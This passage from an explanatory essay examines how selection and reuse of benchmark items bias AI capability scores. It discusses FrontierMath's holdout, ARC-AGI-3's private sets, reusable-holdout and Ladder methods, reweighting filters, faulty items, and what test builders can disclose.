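A separate METR guide describes using new tasks to measure how much extra work improves AI agents. The tasks had played no part in developing the agents, but METR conceded that it might have matched the tasks' difficulty too closely to the best GPT-4 agents, which would exaggerate the improvement. Using new tasks therefore does not remove the bias if builders choose the difficulty with current models in mind.

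FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 338 problems, of which 12 are public. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and can see the solutions to all but a holdout of 50. Epoch AI was still finalising the holdout at the time, and OpenAI would get only the problem statements for it.

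This holdout protects against a developer training on the solutions, but 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. If a model scored around 50%, a gap of up to about 15 points between its scores on these problems and on the other 250 could be due to chance.

The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs abstract puzzle tests for AI, keeps two kinds of hidden task. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, has 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private environments, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*. The semi-private tasks pass through AI companies' servers during testing. ARC Prize requires those companies not to retain the data, but accepts that some tasks may leak over time and releases a new version of the test roughly every year. Only a few trusted parties can access the fully private tasks, which ARC Prize uses for its competition.

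Separate development and audit items guard against leaks and repeated tuning. ARC-AGI-3 needs less protection against selection by models because its builders calibrated it on people. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that they excluded or revised environments that people found too hard. The finding that people can solve 100% of the environments is partly a result of this selection. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a further check, which required that random play of up to a million moves not beat any level after the introductory one.

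The parts of a test may not be equally hard. The public tasks were easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 and about as hard in ARC-AGI-2, and they are harder in ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize checks a submission, it therefore allows the public and semi-private scores to differ by up to 10, 3 and 15 points respectively. A random split makes the parts equally hard on average, so evaluators can interpret a gap between scores more easily.

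But *ARC-AGI-3* also gives a reason not to make the public and private tasks too similar. A developer can have a model generate huge numbers of tasks like the public ones, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on them. The model will then improve on private tasks of the same kind without having seen any. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier tests, intentionally or not. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used the tests' number code for colours even though the prompt never mentioned it.

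The same could happen with a random split if the development items became public. Builders can keep both parts private or ask other people to write additional audit items. *NoeVera* (2026), a paper on AI systems that work with experimental evidence, tuned every system on 24 tasks and tested it on 48 others. It sealed 33 of these before freezing any system, and three outsiders wrote the other 15 afterward.

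WMDP's private biology questions, which the builders withheld as too sensitive to publish, had no model-based filter to correct for.

### When audit items start to guide decisions

An audit set becomes a development set once people use its results to make choices. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally capable versions of a model, grades them all on the 150 audit items and releases the one with the lowest danger score. If each score had an independent standard error of 4.1 points, the released version's score would be about 7.6 points too low on average. Real versions would have partly correlated errors because they are graded on the same items, which would reduce the effect.

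Builders can also bias the audit set by dropping the items that the first graded models solve. Those models then serve as a pilot panel, and the next edition is a filtered test. Builders should instead retire audit items at random or replace the whole set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose a *reusable holdout* that limits what people learn each time they use the held-out data. Applied to a test, it would work like this:

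1. An algorithm compares a model's scores on the development and audit items, with a little random noise in the comparison.
2. If the scores are close, the algorithm returns the development score. The developer learns only that the audit score is similar.
3. If they are far apart, it returns the audit score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

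The guarantee assumes the audit items are independent draws from the population of items the test should represent. The development items can come from anywhere, but a filtered development set would use up the budget quickly because its scores would differ from the audit scores for many models.

The method's guarantee also requires far more items than a dangerous-capability test has. For 20 queries, errors of at most 10 points and 95% confidence, the formula in the main theorem requires more than a million audit items, even with the smallest budget. The formula covers the worst case, so the method may work with far fewer, but builders with 150 items could not rely on the guarantee.

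Dwork and colleagues also describe a scheme with yes-or-no answers that works better for small sets. Suppose evaluators raise an alarm only when the development and audit scores differ widely, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for any model chosen in advance. If they stop after the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm on the twentieth query is at most 2.1%, no matter how the developer used the earlier answers. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to reveal less than the exact score.

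*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses competitions in which teams submit repeatedly and see their scores on a leaderboard. The Ladder algorithm publishes a rounded new score only if a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best, so teams can't exploit small lucky gains.

The Ladder also assumes that items are drawn independently, and its simplest version assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items needed is roughly proportional to the number of accounts. With 20 submissions and a margin of 5 points, Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 8,300 items to keep errors within 15 points with 95% confidence.

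Because the Ladder tracks only the best score so far, it could help evaluators check whether any version of a model has crossed a threshold. It would not help a developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model and wants to know how far the model's score has fallen.

Neither method removes bias that builders introduce by filtering the items before the first use. With only a few hundred items, it is more practical to limit how often anyone grades a model on the audit set, record each use, and write new items when too many decisions have relied on the old ones.

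### Other ways to limit the bias

Test builders who cannot spare a separate audit set can choose items with one group of models and grade another. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) divided models into two groups by who had released them. They chose items using one group's answers, scored the other group, and then swapped the groups, so no developer's models could influence the choice of items used to score them.

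They kept the half of the items that showed the least differential item functioning between model families, and weighted them to preserve the original mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings stayed close to those on the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. The table shows the results for pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one point of each other.

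| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs that swapped places on the chosen items | Typical figure for random items with the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On four of the five benchmarks, the choice of items changed many close comparisons even though the scored models' results were not used to make it. Li points out that the method excludes a model's own results from the choice of items it is graded on, but results from related models released by other owners may still have some of the same effect. The method would also be hard to apply to leading models, since only a few companies develop them. The two groups of models would take different tests, so test builders would need to check that a threshold meant the same on both.

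Builders can also use a larger panel drawn from many model lines. This reduces the penalties that Li measured but provides little evidence about which items will matter for much stronger models.

A third option is to keep a random share of the easy items, as the SMART filter does, and give them more weight. Suppose a pilot model solves 250 of 400 items. The builders keep all 150 that it fails and a random 50 of the 250 it solves, and count each of those 50 five times. The next table shows how a later model would do if the 50 were typical of the 250.

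| | Items the pilot model solved | Items it failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the pool | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| Items kept | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Later model's correct answers on the pool | 225 | 60 | 285 of 400 (71%) |
| Its correct answers on the kept items | 45 | 60 | 105 of 200 (53%) |
| The same with weights | 225 | 60 | 285 of 400 (71%) |

The weights recover the score on the pool, so the builders can keep the original threshold. They also remove the own-vote penalty. If evaluators grade the pilot model on its pilot answers, it gets 50 × 5 = 250 points out of 400, the same as its original score.

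The main drawback is noise, because each of the 50 items is worth 1.25 points of the final score. For the later model in the table, the standard error is about 3.3 points, slightly worse than the 3.2 points from 200 items drawn at random from the pool. The method does better with stronger models. If a model solves 98% of the first group and 80% of the second, the standard error is 1.8 points, compared with 2.0 for a random draw. Builders also get all 150 hard items, where later progress is most likely to appear, instead of the roughly 75 that a random draw would include.

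The fifth has to be chosen at random. Zheng and Yang use weights of the same form but choose items for a particular property, so their weights restore the mix of topics and difficulty without necessarily recovering the full score. Builders also can't rewrite items after the pilot, because the pilot results wouldn't apply to the new versions.

### Faulty, scarce and easy items

One objection to the split is that unpiloted audit items will contain faults. FrontierMath shows how many faults experts can miss. Mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of them and allowed for 10%. Epoch AI's June 2026 update addressed errors in 42%, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Scores rose and rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath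 v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch AI's posts.

Random selection at least leaves the share of faulty items about the same as in the pool. In the earlier example, a filter that kept failures raised that share from 10% to 36%. Builders can also use the development items to learn what kinds of fault to look for, then have experts check the audit items for those faults without running a model.

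Experts can repair more items after grading, but if they check only the ones the model failed, corrections can only raise its score. METR's guidelines allow this bias and let evaluators count a run as a success if a faulty task spoiled it, which errs on the side of caution in a test for dangerous abilities. For an unbiased score, reviewers should check a mix of solved and failed items without knowing which are which.

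Another objection is that expert-written items are too scarce to set aside. But the development items remain useful for testing grading software and improving prompts, and the split can save specialists' time because only the audit items need an expert baseline. With a pool of 400 items, for example, specialists might answer only 150. The objection is stronger for small pools. If builders have only 100 items and set aside 40 for the audit, the standard error at a 50% score is 7.9 points, and they would probably do better to grade models on the whole pool without filtering it.

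An unfiltered set may also be too easy, as WMDP's biology questions were for GPT-4. A model that scores 90% on 150 audit items fails only 15, which leaves its successors little room to improve. Builders can study which kinds of development items the models fail, write new items of those kinds, and split the new items at random before any model tries them. This reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it, because failures due to chance would not carry over to the new items, while lasting weaknesses of the piloted models would.

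### What builders should disclose

Outsiders cannot judge any of these designs without a record of how the builders chose the items. Besides naming the panel and the filter, Li asks builders to explain how they treat ties, keep every panel model's result on every item, and report panel members and their relatives separately from other models. Builders of dangerous-capability tests usually can't publish the items, but they can disclose:

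- the size of the original pool, and how many items they removed at each stage and why;
- whether they split the pool before or after the first model run, and how they made the draw;
- the panel's models and model lines, the number of attempts per item, and the exact filter;
- whether they used the same answers to choose items and to grade models or set the expert baseline;
- every use of the audit items, including the date, the model, who saw the results, and any later changes to the items;
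- which funders, AI developers or other outsiders have seen the items or solutions.

FrontierMath illustrates why outside access belongs on the list. Epoch AI acknowledged that many contributors had not known the details of OpenAI's involvement. Builders can also let others verify the timing of the split by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the audit items before piloting begins. This short code reveals nothing useful about the items, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them, so an auditor with access to the items could later confirm that they are unchanged.
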